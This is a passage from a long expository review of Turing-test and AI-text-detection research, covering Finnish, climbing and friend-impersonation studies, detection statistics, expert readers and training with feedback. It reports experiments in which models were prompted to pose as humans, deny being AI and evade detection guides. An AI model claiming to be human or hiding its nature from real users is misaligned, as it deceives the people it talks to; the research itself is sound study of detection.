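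This doesn't excuse every failure. Pagan and colleagues gave their models examples, context and further training, and the classifier could still pick them out. The remaining differences may come partly from a real limit of small models and partly from assistant training, which would fit the better results of models that never had that training. Experimenters can only distinguish habit from inability by trying to remove the habit, and a tell that survives every attempt should count against the model.

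The purpose of the test also matters. If the aim is to find out whether people can detect the chatbots now in use, a chatbot's reliable disclosure that it is an AI is a good way to detect it. But if developers made disclosure impossible to override, testing how well a machine can imitate a person would require a version of the model without that safeguard.

Passing the test does not prove general intelligence. Turing argued that if we can't tell the machine from the person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. That argument is strongest when interrogators have examined a wide range of abilities. A model can avoid most questions that would test those abilities by posing as someone who is bad at maths and happy to admit ignorance, and few interrogators in these experiments asked such questions.

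The 2024 results suggest that general ability has little effect on the score. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5, but its score of 54% was not significantly higher than GPT-3.5's 50%. With only about 100 games for each model, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points or more. Still, a good measure of intelligence should have separated the two models clearly.

Passing does require some ability. ELIZA has never come close, and in San Diego LLaMa won fewer games than GPT-4.5 with the same persona prompt. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is only one part of that. In 1950, lack of intelligence was the main thing that kept a machine from seeming human. Now an interrogator who reads "no clue" can't tell whether the witness is hiding the answer or doesn't know it.

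## Interrogators who share a language, a pastime or an acquaintance with the human witness

General-knowledge questions reveal little if a witness can claim not to know the answer. A question about something the interrogator and the human witness have in common could reveal more, since the human should be able to answer it. The San Diego undergraduates questioned fellow students and were more accurate than the Prolific workers, but it is unclear how much the shared campus contributed. Other researchers have tested interrogators who share a language, a sport or a friend with the human witness.

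### Spotting an outsider

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, describe a game they use to study how well one group of people understands another. The interrogator (the "judge") belongs to the group being imitated and questions another member, who answers naturally (the "non-pretender"), and an outsider, who pretends to belong (the "pretender").

An outsider who passes as a member of a group has interactional expertise, the ability to talk like a member without being able to do what members do. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, recounts being tested for it after decades of studying physicists who work on gravitational waves. One physicist set seven technical questions, none of them mathematical, and Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was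 his. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

Collins also reports that blind people were far better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind (86% to 13%). The usual explanation, given by Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) in *The Modified Imitation Game*, is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind.

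A language model has likewise been trained on a great deal of talk about things it has never done. Collins conjectures that a person with the fullest interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any language-only test. If that also held for machines, it would undermine Kapor's argument that a machine without a body couldn't fool a good interrogator. But Collins thinks people acquire this expertise by spending time in a community and can't get it from reading its publications alone. In 2016 he called fluent speech by computers a distant dream, so he didn't have anything like today's models in mind.

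Collins and Evans emphasise that the result depends on all three players, including how well the interrogator understands the outsiders. In one of their examples, people with normal colour vision often assume, wrongly, that colour-blind people read traffic lights by position. A colour-blind interrogator who knows about this mistake can ask a question that invites it. To do the same to a machine, an interrogator would have to know what language models get wrong, and speaking Finnish or rock climbing does not alone teach that.

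### The identification ratio

Researchers who run these games often score them with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Interrogators rate their confidence in each verdict, and verdicts with the lowest rating count as undecided, whether or not they are correct. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is incorrect, and 0 on average if interrogators guess.

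Collins's nine physicists scored a ratio of (0 − 2) / 9, or −0.22. Interrogators at Canterbury scored 0.95 against GPT-4-Turbo, and those in San Diego scored −0.19 against GPT-5 in the 15-minute games. If undecided verdicts are split evenly between right and wrong, a ratio converts to an accuracy of (1 + ratio) / 2, which is 39% for the physicists.

A ratio near zero can mean that all the interrogators were unsure, or that half were confidently right and half confidently wrong, so the three counts are worth reporting alongside the ratio.

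### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used this ratio in a three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2, run in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the model to fail, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Finland also has one of Europe's highest rates of AI use, so its people might be quick to recognise a model's writing. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

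The researchers recruited participants through a Tampere University database and raffled four €50 gift cards among them. Of the 66 people who registered, 83% used language models at least monthly. Thirty-six completed the experiment, each playing one game as the interrogator while answering another participant's questions on the same screen.

The interrogator typed a question, and the answers from the person and the machine appeared together, so the machine's speed couldn't give it away. The interrogator then chose the answer that seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three questions, they gave a final verdict on the whole exchange.

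Games in the Finnish test had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median interrogator asked only five questions. That is fewer than half the number of messages San Diego's interrogators sent each witness in 15 minutes. Interrogators in the Finnish test presumably spent much of the time answering someone else's questions and waiting for replies, so the test provides little evidence about how a model would cope with an hour of continuous questioning.

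In the final verdicts, 17 interrogators were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided. The identification ratio was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 51%. The model passed because the ratio did not differ significantly from zero, the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance.

With only 36 games, the true ratio could plausibly lie between about −0.30 and 0.36, so the test can't rule out a moderate ability to catch the model. It also can't settle the researchers' other prediction, that Finns would do better than Americans had done in English. The Finns' 51% was higher than the 41% that San Diego's interrogators achieved against GPT-5, but the difference could be due to chance, and the two experiments used different models, prompts and rules.

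Interrogators became more certain during the questioning, but not more accurate. They were undecided in 24% of their verdicts on individual questions and 8% of their final verdicts, while the ratio stayed close to zero (−0.02 and 0.03, respectively).

### A prompt written by the model

Segersven and Henttonen told the model about the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt that would let a language model answer credibly as the imitator. They did this, rather than write a persona themselves, to reduce their own influence on the result and to give other researchers a procedure they could repeat in other languages.

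The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who was used to typing quickly on a phone. The character should seem ordinary, not intelligent or helpful. It could hesitate, forget details, dodge questions and change its mind slightly, but should avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. It should say it was human if asked.

These instructions address most of the tells of a default assistant. The models tested in San Diego hadn't adopted this approach with only a basic prompt, but ChatGPT 5.2 could describe it when the researchers asked it for a prompt. It may have reasoned this out or learned it from published accounts of earlier Turing tests. Segersven and Henttonen didn't test it without the prompt, so it's unclear whether it would have behaved this way on its own.

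Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction, asking the model to write an answer about as long as the human witness's. A machine in an ordinary Turing test wouldn't have information about the length of the human's answer. They acknowledge that this may have helped the model, but they wanted to prevent interrogators from identifying it by length alone. They suggest running the test with and without the length information to measure its effect.

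### How slang misled the interrogators

The researchers sorted the 178 verdicts on individual questions by the main reason the interrogator gave.

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal life, such as memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| What language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
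| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Interrogators based 58 verdicts on language, and these were wrong much more often than right. Without them, the overall ratio would have been about 0.13 (an accuracy of 57%) instead of −0.02. Half of the interrogators judged by language on their first question.

Segersven and Henttonen use one exchange to illustrate how judging by language went wrong. The interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what other people think, and to enjoy your hobbies even if they are a bit embarrassing. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator picked the first witness because of a missing comma and the word "mee", colloquial Finnish for "goes".

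Sixteen interrogators gave colloquial language as a reason, in 23 verdicts, and always treated it as a sign of a human. Only 2 of those verdicts were correct, while 15 were incorrect and 6 undecided. Treating colloquial language as a sign of the machine would have worked very well in this experiment, but it would stop working if a different prompt made the model write more formally.

In earlier imitation games between people, verdicts based on language were the most accurate. A human outsider who has learned a group's way of speaking late, or only from a distance, makes mistakes that a member notices. The Finnish interrogators could judge what sounded natural in their language, but many wrongly believed that a machine couldn't write that way. Sharing a language with the human witness may even have made their verdicts less accurate, by leading them to trust a clue that no longer worked.

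Questions about personal life seem to have worked better than in San Diego, where interrogators who asked about human experiences were among the least accurate. This may be partly because Jones and Bergen classified the questions, while Segersven and Henttonen mainly classified the reasons for the verdicts. The latter would count a question about childhood as language if the interrogator judged the answer by its slang. A personal question may therefore help only if the interrogator pays attention to what the witness says.

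The highest ratio, for verdicts based on what language models can and can't do, narrowly missed statistical significance. It fits with the success in San Diego of attempts to override a model's instructions, but here too, the interrogators who chose this strategy may have been better at the game. The categories were also hard to apply. The two researchers initially disagreed on how to classify 69 of the 178 verdicts and settled those by discussion.

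The test had no comparison group of interrogators who didn't share the witnesses' background. Finding one would be difficult, because the interrogators had to understand Finnish. Researchers could instead give the same transcripts to native speakers and to fluent foreigners.

### Climbers and programmers

A pastime or profession might be harder to fake than a language, because the people who practise it share experiences that few others have had. Segersven and Arminen (2025) tested this in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, a pilot study in which rock climbers tried to tell another climber from ChatGPT-4. The interrogators could ask anything they thought would expose the machine.

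In *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, Segersven and Mannila report that the model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation but fell short on knowledge that comes from experience, especially bodily experience. It reproduced climbing jargon and facts convincingly but did worse on fear and the discipline of training. A climber who has frozen halfway up a wall may notice when an answer about fear is too general, even if it is correct.

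The climbing test supports Kapor's view more than the Finnish test does. But Segersven and Arminen used an older model, so the difference may come from improvements in the models rather than from the subject. In the Finnish test, the 14 verdicts based on physical surroundings or bodily experience were no better than chance. That is a small number, and those verdicts concerned ordinary life, which people write about far more than the fear of falling off a cliff. Repeating the climbing test with a current model would show whether interrogators can still identify it by its answers about fear and training.

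Segersven and Mannila also describe a game between professional programmers and a language model. The interrogator asked what the witnesses do when they get stuck on a programming task. The model gave a neat sequence of steps, from understanding the problem to asking colleagues for help. The human programmer said it depended on the problem, and they would search for information before asking a colleague who knew the subject.

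The interrogator correctly picked the human, partly because programming problems vary so much that a single procedure seemed unrealistic, a judgment that draws on experience of the job. But the interrogator also thought the model's answer read like a list, which anyone familiar with chatbots could have noticed and a better prompt would fix.

To find out how much an insider's experience contributes, researchers need to show the same answers to outsiders. Arsal and colleagues did this with descriptions of crossing a street, some genuine and some pretended, which they collected from blind and sighted people. Three groups judged the descriptions: blind people, sighted people who rarely met anyone blind, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. The same design could use climbers, non-climbers and climbing instructors who no longer climb to separate knowledge of the sport from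 a general ability to recognise a machine.

### Friends of the human witness

An interrogator who knows the human witness personally has the most specific background to draw on. However, this changes the task from identifying a human to identifying a particular person, and a human stranger would also find it hard to pass as that person.

In Wellyanto and colleagues' game, a machine imitated the study's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model already old when they published their results. The researchers gave it his personality test scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software also retrieved relevant passages from an archive of about 434,000 messages that he and his contacts had exchanged over ten years.

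The interrogators were 20 friends and colleagues of the human witness, all men, who had known him for 2 to 13 years (6.5 on average). Nobody told them that an AI was playing. They had up to ten minutes in a shared chat room to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and then had to decide which of two players was their friend.

| Players posing as the target | Interrogators' choice | Rounds |
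|---|---|---|
| The author and the machine | The author | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| The machine and a human friend | The machine | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Another person and their human friend (no machine) | The real person | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The last row comes from a separate experiment with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. None of these results differs significantly from chance, so the study doesn't establish that friends could recognise the author, or that the machine imitated him better than his friends did.

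The all-human rounds suggest that the rules removed much of the advantage of knowing the target. The prescribed topics had little to do with the players' lives, and players in those rounds risked disqualification if they asked unrelated personal questions. The human impersonators also knew the target, so they could draw on the same shared knowledge as the interrogator.

Personal knowledge could help when it did come up. One interrogator correctly identified the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The machine received the same exchange but didn't respond to the reference. Another interrogator noticed that the player he suspected hadn't reacted to being called incompetent, whereas the author would have pushed back.

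The machine imitated the author's style but often exaggerated it. Interrogators complained about too many emojis, a repeated "yo bruh", and a "let's gooooo" that came too early. Even so, five of the seven who chose the machine over the author said they had relied on writing style, so they, like the Finnish interrogators, had trusted a feature that the machine could copy.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. An adversarial test would tell all of them in advance that a player might be an AI, which might improve their accuracy. The author also had to answer two chats at once, and every interrogator had already seen the machine's messages in an earlier round. Both conditions could have affected the results in either direction.

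In Shi, Jimenez and colleagues' (2025) *IMPersona*, 114 participants chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. They were aware that they might be talking to a machine. After each conversation, they said which it was and learned the answer before starting the next.

The best prompt-based model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed as the real person in 25% of its games. A much smaller Llama model with eight billion parameters passed in 44% after the researchers trained it on the person's messages and gave it a system for retrieving memories. The real people convinced their acquaintances in 71% of their games.

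The formula from the first section converts the small Llama model's result to a three-party win rate of about 37%, close to the 35% that Wellyanto and colleagues' machine achieved against the author. This may be a coincidence, since their study had few rounds and used different rules.

Shi and colleagues set some topics that required personal knowledge, such as describing a favourite holiday. On these topics, participants rated the small model's humanness at an average of 3.5 out of 7 without its memory system and 4.2 with it, compared with 5.1 for the real people. The gain from the memory system could be chance, but it suggests that shared memories help an interrogator less once a machine has access to someone's old messages.

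### Friends compared with strangers

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that shared background can help. A volunteer supplied more than ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about opinions. Five systems built on a seven-billion-parameter model answered the same questions while imitating the volunteer. The volunteer's friends and a group of strangers then ranked the six replies to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's own.

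Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real reply first more often than any system's. But five strangers, who had only a basic profile, significantly preferred the replies of a system that could retrieve the volunteer's old messages without having been trained on them. Systems of that kind did worst among the friends.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The system that the strangers had liked best said it leaned towards big cities but sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A stranger has no reason to find that balanced answer suspicious, but a friend may know that the volunteer isn't so even-handed.

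The experiment was small, with 12 judges and one volunteer, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Because the model was also small, it is unclear whether a leading model would have fooled the friends. But friends and strangers followed the same procedure, so comparing them is more informative than comparing detection rates from different experiments.

The Kurzweil–Kapor wager bars interrogators who know the human witnesses. This is sensible for a test of whether a machine can pass as human, because friends could identify each other by mentioning something only they knew, and a human stranger would fail that check as surely as a machine. The rule still allows interrogators and witnesses to share a language, a profession or a sport, which would let interrogators ask detailed questions without making the game trivial.

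The Metaculus rules require all interrogators and human witnesses to be experts on AI and its failures, which would be a more useful background to share. In Finland, the interrogators came from a general pool of volunteers, yet verdicts based on what language models can and can't do still had the highest identification ratio.

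## Is the difference absent from the text, or missed by the reader?

The Finnish interrogators failed to identify the model even though its colloquial language could have revealed it. They noticed the language but took it as a sign of a human.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate two reasons why an interrogator might fail to catch a machine:

- **Failure of encoding.** The machine's text no longer differs from human text, so no reader could do better than chance.
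- **Failure of readout.** The text still differs, but the interrogator ignores the difference or draws the wrong conclusion from it. A better reader might succeed.

A machine's win rate doesn't show whether its writing matches human writing or differs in ways the interrogators miss. Suppose two machines both pass the test by winning half of their games. Machine A writes exactly as people do. Machine B ends every message with a full stop, which none of the human witnesses do, but the interrogators miss this because they pay attention only to slang. They could identify Machine B if they were told to check for full stops, but no training would help them identify Machine A.

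It is much easier to prove that a difference exists in the text than that it doesn't. One reader who is reliably right or reliably wrong proves that it exists, but even if a hundred readers perform at chance, the next might still detect one.

### Two answers to the same question

Zhao and colleagues used answers to the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to measure how well someone understands what other people think and intend. Each story involves something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with an open question about a character's thoughts or behaviour. The researchers kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't identify an author by a failure to understand the story.

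Researchers paired 119 answers by GPT-4 and 120 by GPT-5 with human answers to the same questions. They recruited 3,824 people through Prolific to judge one pair each. About half had to pick the answer written by a person, and the rest the one written by AI. Participants also rated their confidence and explained their choice.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each judging the pairs that included its own answers. The models were not instructed to imitate a person when they wrote those answers, so they wrote without a persona.

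### How d′ works

Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' performance with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which separates the ability to tell two answers apart from a habit of choosing whichever comes first. For someone looking for the AI's answer, a hit means choosing the first answer when the AI wrote it. A false alarm means choosing the first answer when the AI wrote the second. The formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

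The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 75% into 0.67 and 25% into −0.67.

A judge who always chooses the first answer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Because the two rates are equal, d′ is 0, the same as for guessing. A judge with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% has a d′ of about 1.35 and is right 75% of the time. People looking for GPT-4's answers had a d′ of 1.36, so they were right in roughly three pairs out of four.

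More generally, a judge with no preference for either position has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Some researchers divide d′ by the square root of 2 when judges choose between two alternatives. Zhao and colleagues don't, so their values look larger than those from studies that do.

The table gives d′ for each group, with the accuracy from this formula in brackets.

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
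|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 (75%) | 0.77 (65%) |
| People looking for the human's answer | 1.10 (71%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-4 looking for the AI's answer | 0.79 (65%) | not tested |
| GPT-4 looking for the human's answer | −1.11 (29%) | not tested |
| GPT-5 looking for the AI's answer | not tested | 2.09 (85%) |
| GPT-5 looking for the human's answer | not tested | 2.01 (84%) |

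GPT-5 was probably right more often than these percentages suggest. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, using only eight verdicts per task. They also adjusted perfect scores, which would otherwise make d′ infinite, and the adjustment limits d′ to about 2.56. Calculated this way, d′ is about 2 for a judge who is right nine times out of ten.

### How much of the difference people missed

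To find out how much the answers revealed about who wrote them, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 12 features, including length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. It picked out the human answer with 98% accuracy when the other answer came from GPT-4 and 93% when it came from GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were harder to distinguish from people's, but a large difference remained. People who were right only 55% or 65% of the time missed most of that difference.

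The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while each person saw one pair and never learned the answer. Its accuracy is still a fair measure of the differences a prepared reader could use. It may be too low, because the 12 features could leave out other useful differences.

Part of the decline in people's performance came from the text and part from how they read it. The formula for d′ gives a rough way to separate the two. The classifier's accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 4.2 for GPT-4 and 2.9 for GPT-5, a fall of about a third. If people had kept using the same share of the available information, their d′ would have fallen from 1.36 to about 0.92 when looking for the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to about 0.75 when looking for the human's. It actually fell to 0.77 and 0.27.

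By this estimate, the change in the text explains most of the decline among people looking for the AI, but less than half of the decline among people looking for the human. The estimate is imprecise because the classifier made so few errors with GPT-4 that one or two more would change it noticeably.

People judging GPT-5's answers did significantly better when asked to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the human's, even though identifying one answer in a pair also identifies the other. In three-party Turing tests, including those in San Diego, interrogators are usually asked to choose the human. An experimenter could ask half of them to choose the machine instead and see whether accuracy also rises in live conversation.

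### Looking for last year's clues

GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and contained fewer typing errors. Judges correctly associated longer answers with AI. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer than people's. Denser punctuation and a lack of typing errors became the best clues, but judges made little use of them and continued to rely on length.

Zhao and colleagues measured this mismatch by comparing the weight each feature had in people's choices with its weight in the classifier. A score of 1 means the two sets of weights match, and 0 means they are unrelated. For people looking for the human's answer, the score fell from 0.70 with GPT-4 to 0.35 with GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored 0.92.

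GPT-4's negative d′ had a similar explanation. Length was the most useful feature in the text, but GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer as the human's, and the longer answer was usually the AI's. It also strongly favoured the first answer.

The 12 features came from the reasons that human and AI judges gave for their choices, so between them the judges had mentioned the clues that the classifier needed. Most people did not know which clues still worked or how much weight to give each one.

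With GPT-5's answers, frequent chatbot users did better than other people when looking for the AI, and they paid more attention to punctuation and typing errors. They did no better when looking for the human, or in either task with GPT-4's answers. In the San Diego live chats, experience with chatbots made no consistent difference.

The researchers also checked whether judges' explanations matched their choices. People's explanations matched moderately well, which gives some support to the reasons interrogators report in Turing tests. GPT-5's were less reliable. It named several of the features it used but sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI but treated it as a sign of a human when making its choices.

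### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Models released after GPT-5, which dates from 2025, haven't removed the remaining differences, at least in ordinary documents. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models about 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction, and asked who had written each one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English.

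The researchers also gave a smaller sample to 72 models released over about two years. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged authorship with 55% accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2, from 2026, reached 94%. Both models read the same documents, so the improvement came entirely from better reading. Someone who had tested only GPT-4o could easily have concluded that the prose contained few signs of who wrote it.

The documents averaged 751 words, so these results say little about short messages, and detecting AI in chat transcripts is a separate problem.

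### What a written answer can't show

The judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiment couldn't ask questions. In a live test, the interrogator's questions determine which differences between the machine and the person appear in the text. Suppose a machine can't keep an invented childhood consistent. If the interrogator doesn't ask about the childhood twice, the transcript contains no contradiction for even a perfect reader to find.

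An interrogator can also fail by never asking a question that would expose the machine, which is a third way to fail in addition to the two that Zhao and colleagues describe. Analysing the transcripts of a Turing test can reveal clues that the interrogator overlooked, but not what a better question would have exposed. If a classifier can't tell the machine from a human in friendly small talk, hostile questioning might still expose it.

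*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* suggests how large the effect of live questioning might be. Judges who questioned GPT-3.5 live on a phone app made no mistakes, while accuracy was far lower in the study's tests with finished conversations. But the setting also changed in other ways, and people typing on phones differed in speed, style and how much they wrote, so live questioning may not explain the whole gap.

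In the written answers, neither the people nor the models were trying to convince anyone that they were human. A persona prompt would probably change punctuation and typing errors first, since they are among the easiest features to alter. The 93% accuracy therefore probably overstates how well a classifier would do against a well-prompted witness. Pagan and colleagues found a smaller but persistent difference after giving their models much more help.

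### Readers who work with AI text

If people miss differences that are present, more skilled readers should do better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested this with 300 English non-fiction articles, each under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle.

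The researchers first hired five freelancers. Four never used language models or didn't use them for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience like the fifth's, and all of them did well too.

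These five experts flagged 93% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI-written, along with about 3% of the human ones. They then judged four more batches, which included articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles across all five batches. They had no training and received no feedback on their mistakes.

For the last and most adversarial batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, collected these in a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook. The experts became less confident, but their majority vote was still right on all 60 articles. Even a detailed list of tells was not enough for this model to remove them from this kind of text.

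Non-experts suspected any unusual or fancy word, while experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, when the opposite was true. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, and so mistook the work of many human journalists for AI writing. They were nearly as confident as the experts, rating their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with the experts' 4.4.

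A majority vote is more reliable than a single interrogator. Each expert judged about 79% to 96% of all the articles correctly. They tended to notice different clues, such as unnatural quotations, lists of three examples, or invented people named Emily or Sarah, so one expert's mistakes often didn't affect the verdict. In a Turing test, several experts could read each conversation and vote.

One expert detected at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to evade detection. Russell and colleagues attribute the failure to informality, because the expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and o1-pro used plenty of both. The Finnish interrogators made the same mistake, which helps a model with a casual persona pass as human in a Turing test.

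The study had only nine readers, so it can't show how common this skill is. But Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans*, found similar ability in 19 students and researchers who had worked with language models. Each judged texts in their native language, and they averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. Among other differences, they noticed that human texts had more specific names, numbers and places, and varied more in length and structure.

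### The kind of expertise that helps

Knowing a subject well seems to help much less than knowing how AI writes. *Is it Cake or is it AI* (2026), a review of detection experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections*, 28 medical teachers each judged four short essays about clinical placements. They judged 2.7 of the four correctly on average, compared with the two expected from guessing.

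How often someone uses a chatbot may also be too crude a measure of expertise. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day sees a lot of AI text but has no reason to study it, whereas someone who edits such text for a living has to notice what is wrong with it. This could explain why Russell and colleagues found a large effect while the San Diego experiments found no consistent one. No experiment has tested this explanation by putting professional editors of AI text in a live Turing test against a model with a good persona.

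The Metaculus requirement for AI experts might therefore select the wrong people. A researcher who designs language models may be worse at recognising their prose than a copy editor. Organisers could choose interrogators by testing them on sample conversations rather than by job title.

### Training with feedback

Practice with feedback could help people who don't have this experience, though early attempts at training were discouraging. *Is This Book AI-Generated* (2026) reports that training raised people's accuracy to only about 55% on text from GPT-3, a model released in 2020.

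A more recent Czech experiment, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, had better results. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text and told it to continue in the same style. They paired about 100 words of its continuation with about 100 words of the real one. Each of 254 native speakers judged 17 pairs. One group learned the right answer after each pair, while the other learned its results only at the end.

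The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. The feedback group's odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't improve. Because 65.1% is an average over the whole session, the feedback group was probably somewhat more accurate than that by the end.

Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting bad assumptions. Participants tended to think the more readable text was the human one, but this tendency was weaker in the group with feedback. Without feedback, people were less likely to be right when they felt more confident, and several were wrong so consistently that they must have been using a clue backwards. Nobody in the feedback group was consistently wrong in this way.

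Improvement after a few minutes of practice is good evidence that part of the usual failure comes from readers missing differences that are in the text, since practice can't change the text. It also suggests that the San Diego interrogators, who never learned whether they were right, might have improved with feedback. But 65% is far below what Russell and colleagues' experts achieved, and how often the Czech participants used AI made no significant difference. The texts in the two studies differed in language, length and how closely the model was imitating a human style, so it is unclear how much of the gap further training could close.

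What people learn may also go out of date. Anyone trained on GPT-4's answers to the Strange Stories would have learned to look for length, which stopped working with GPT-5. Interrogators preparing for an adversarial test should practise on a range of recent models with different personas, so they don't rely on cues specific to one model.

Lapses in concentration may limit how much practice helps in a long session. In *Can Humans Tell* (2026), 1,054 people judged news texts and did no better than chance, and their performance declined after about 30 items. Reading unrelated news items is more monotonous than questioning someone, but an interrogator in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager would face eight hours of interviews per trial.

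### Why an article may be easier than a chat

The experts' results may not carry over to Turing tests, because an article contains much more text than a short chat. In *How Short Is Too Short*, Janga and Zhan (2026) analyse how length affects detectors that score each token (a word or part of a word) and average the scores. A few unusual words can distort the average in a short text, but their effects tend to cancel out in a longer one, while any consistent difference between human and machine writing remains.

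If human and machine scores vary equally, their assumptions lead to a simple formula:

d′ = √(ρn) × (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Here *n* is the number of tokens, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores for machine and human tokens, and σ measures how much individual scores vary. The factor ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for neighbouring tokens partly repeating the same evidence. Because *n* is under a square root, a reader needs four times as much text to double d′, or to keep d′ the same if the difference per token halves.

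People looking for the human's answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. If their judgement followed this formula, they would need about 17 times as much text from GPT-5 to do as well as they did against GPT-4. People don't average scores token by token, so this only illustrates how quickly the required text can grow.

Real detectors also do much worse on short texts. Janga and Zhan set a detector called Binoculars so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of human texts. It caught 59% of machine texts at 200 tokens, but only 11% at ten tokens, about the length of one chat message. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a human reader, who was right on 93% to 100% of Arabic news articles but only 50% of tweets. However, the tweets were also harder because they were shown one at a time, while the articles were shown in pairs.

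Detection depends on the kind of text and the detector, as well as the text's length. One reader in the study by Wang and colleagues scored 51% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this kind of text to the large amount of Wikipedia that models learn from. *READER* (2026) describes a detector that was right more than 90% of the time even on passages shorter than 150 tokens.

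At ten words per message, a typical witness in San Diego's five-minute games would have written about 40 words. That is too few to show many of the clues that experts find in articles, such as a formulaic conclusion or several quotations in the same voice. At the pace of the 15-minute games, each witness in a two-hour interview would write about 880 words, as many as in one of the longer articles in Russell and colleagues' study.

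More text helps only if the interrogator reads it correctly. Someone who treats slang as proof that a witness is human will become more certain with every casual message, but no more accurate. An interrogator with two hours and no message limit could ask both witnesses to write a few hundred words. A witness could refuse, as Turing's imagined witness did when asked for a sonnet, but a person trying to prove that they are human would have good reason to write it.

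## Machines as interrogators

A machine might make better use of a long conversation than a person would. In an inverted test, a machine does the judging. The best programs judged the San Diego conversations much more accurately than the people who had conducted them. But chatbots that had to write their own questions have mostly failed.

### Watt's inverted test

The idea of using a machine as the interrogator is older than large language models. Watt (1996), in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, argues that the ordinary test relies on "naive psychology", an evolved ability that people use to predict and understand one another. This ability biases interrogators when they decide whether something has a mind, so their verdict depends on their own psychology as well as on the machine's behaviour. The inverted test makes the machine the judge to show whether it attributes minds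 as people do.

According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, Watt would have counted a machine as passing if it judged as well as people, because that would suggest it had a similar idea of how humans and machines behave. A machine that did better than people might have a different kind of intelligence. The difference matters less to the organiser of an adversarial test, who needs a judge that makes few mistakes, whether or not it reasons like a person.

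### Reading a conversation and conducting one

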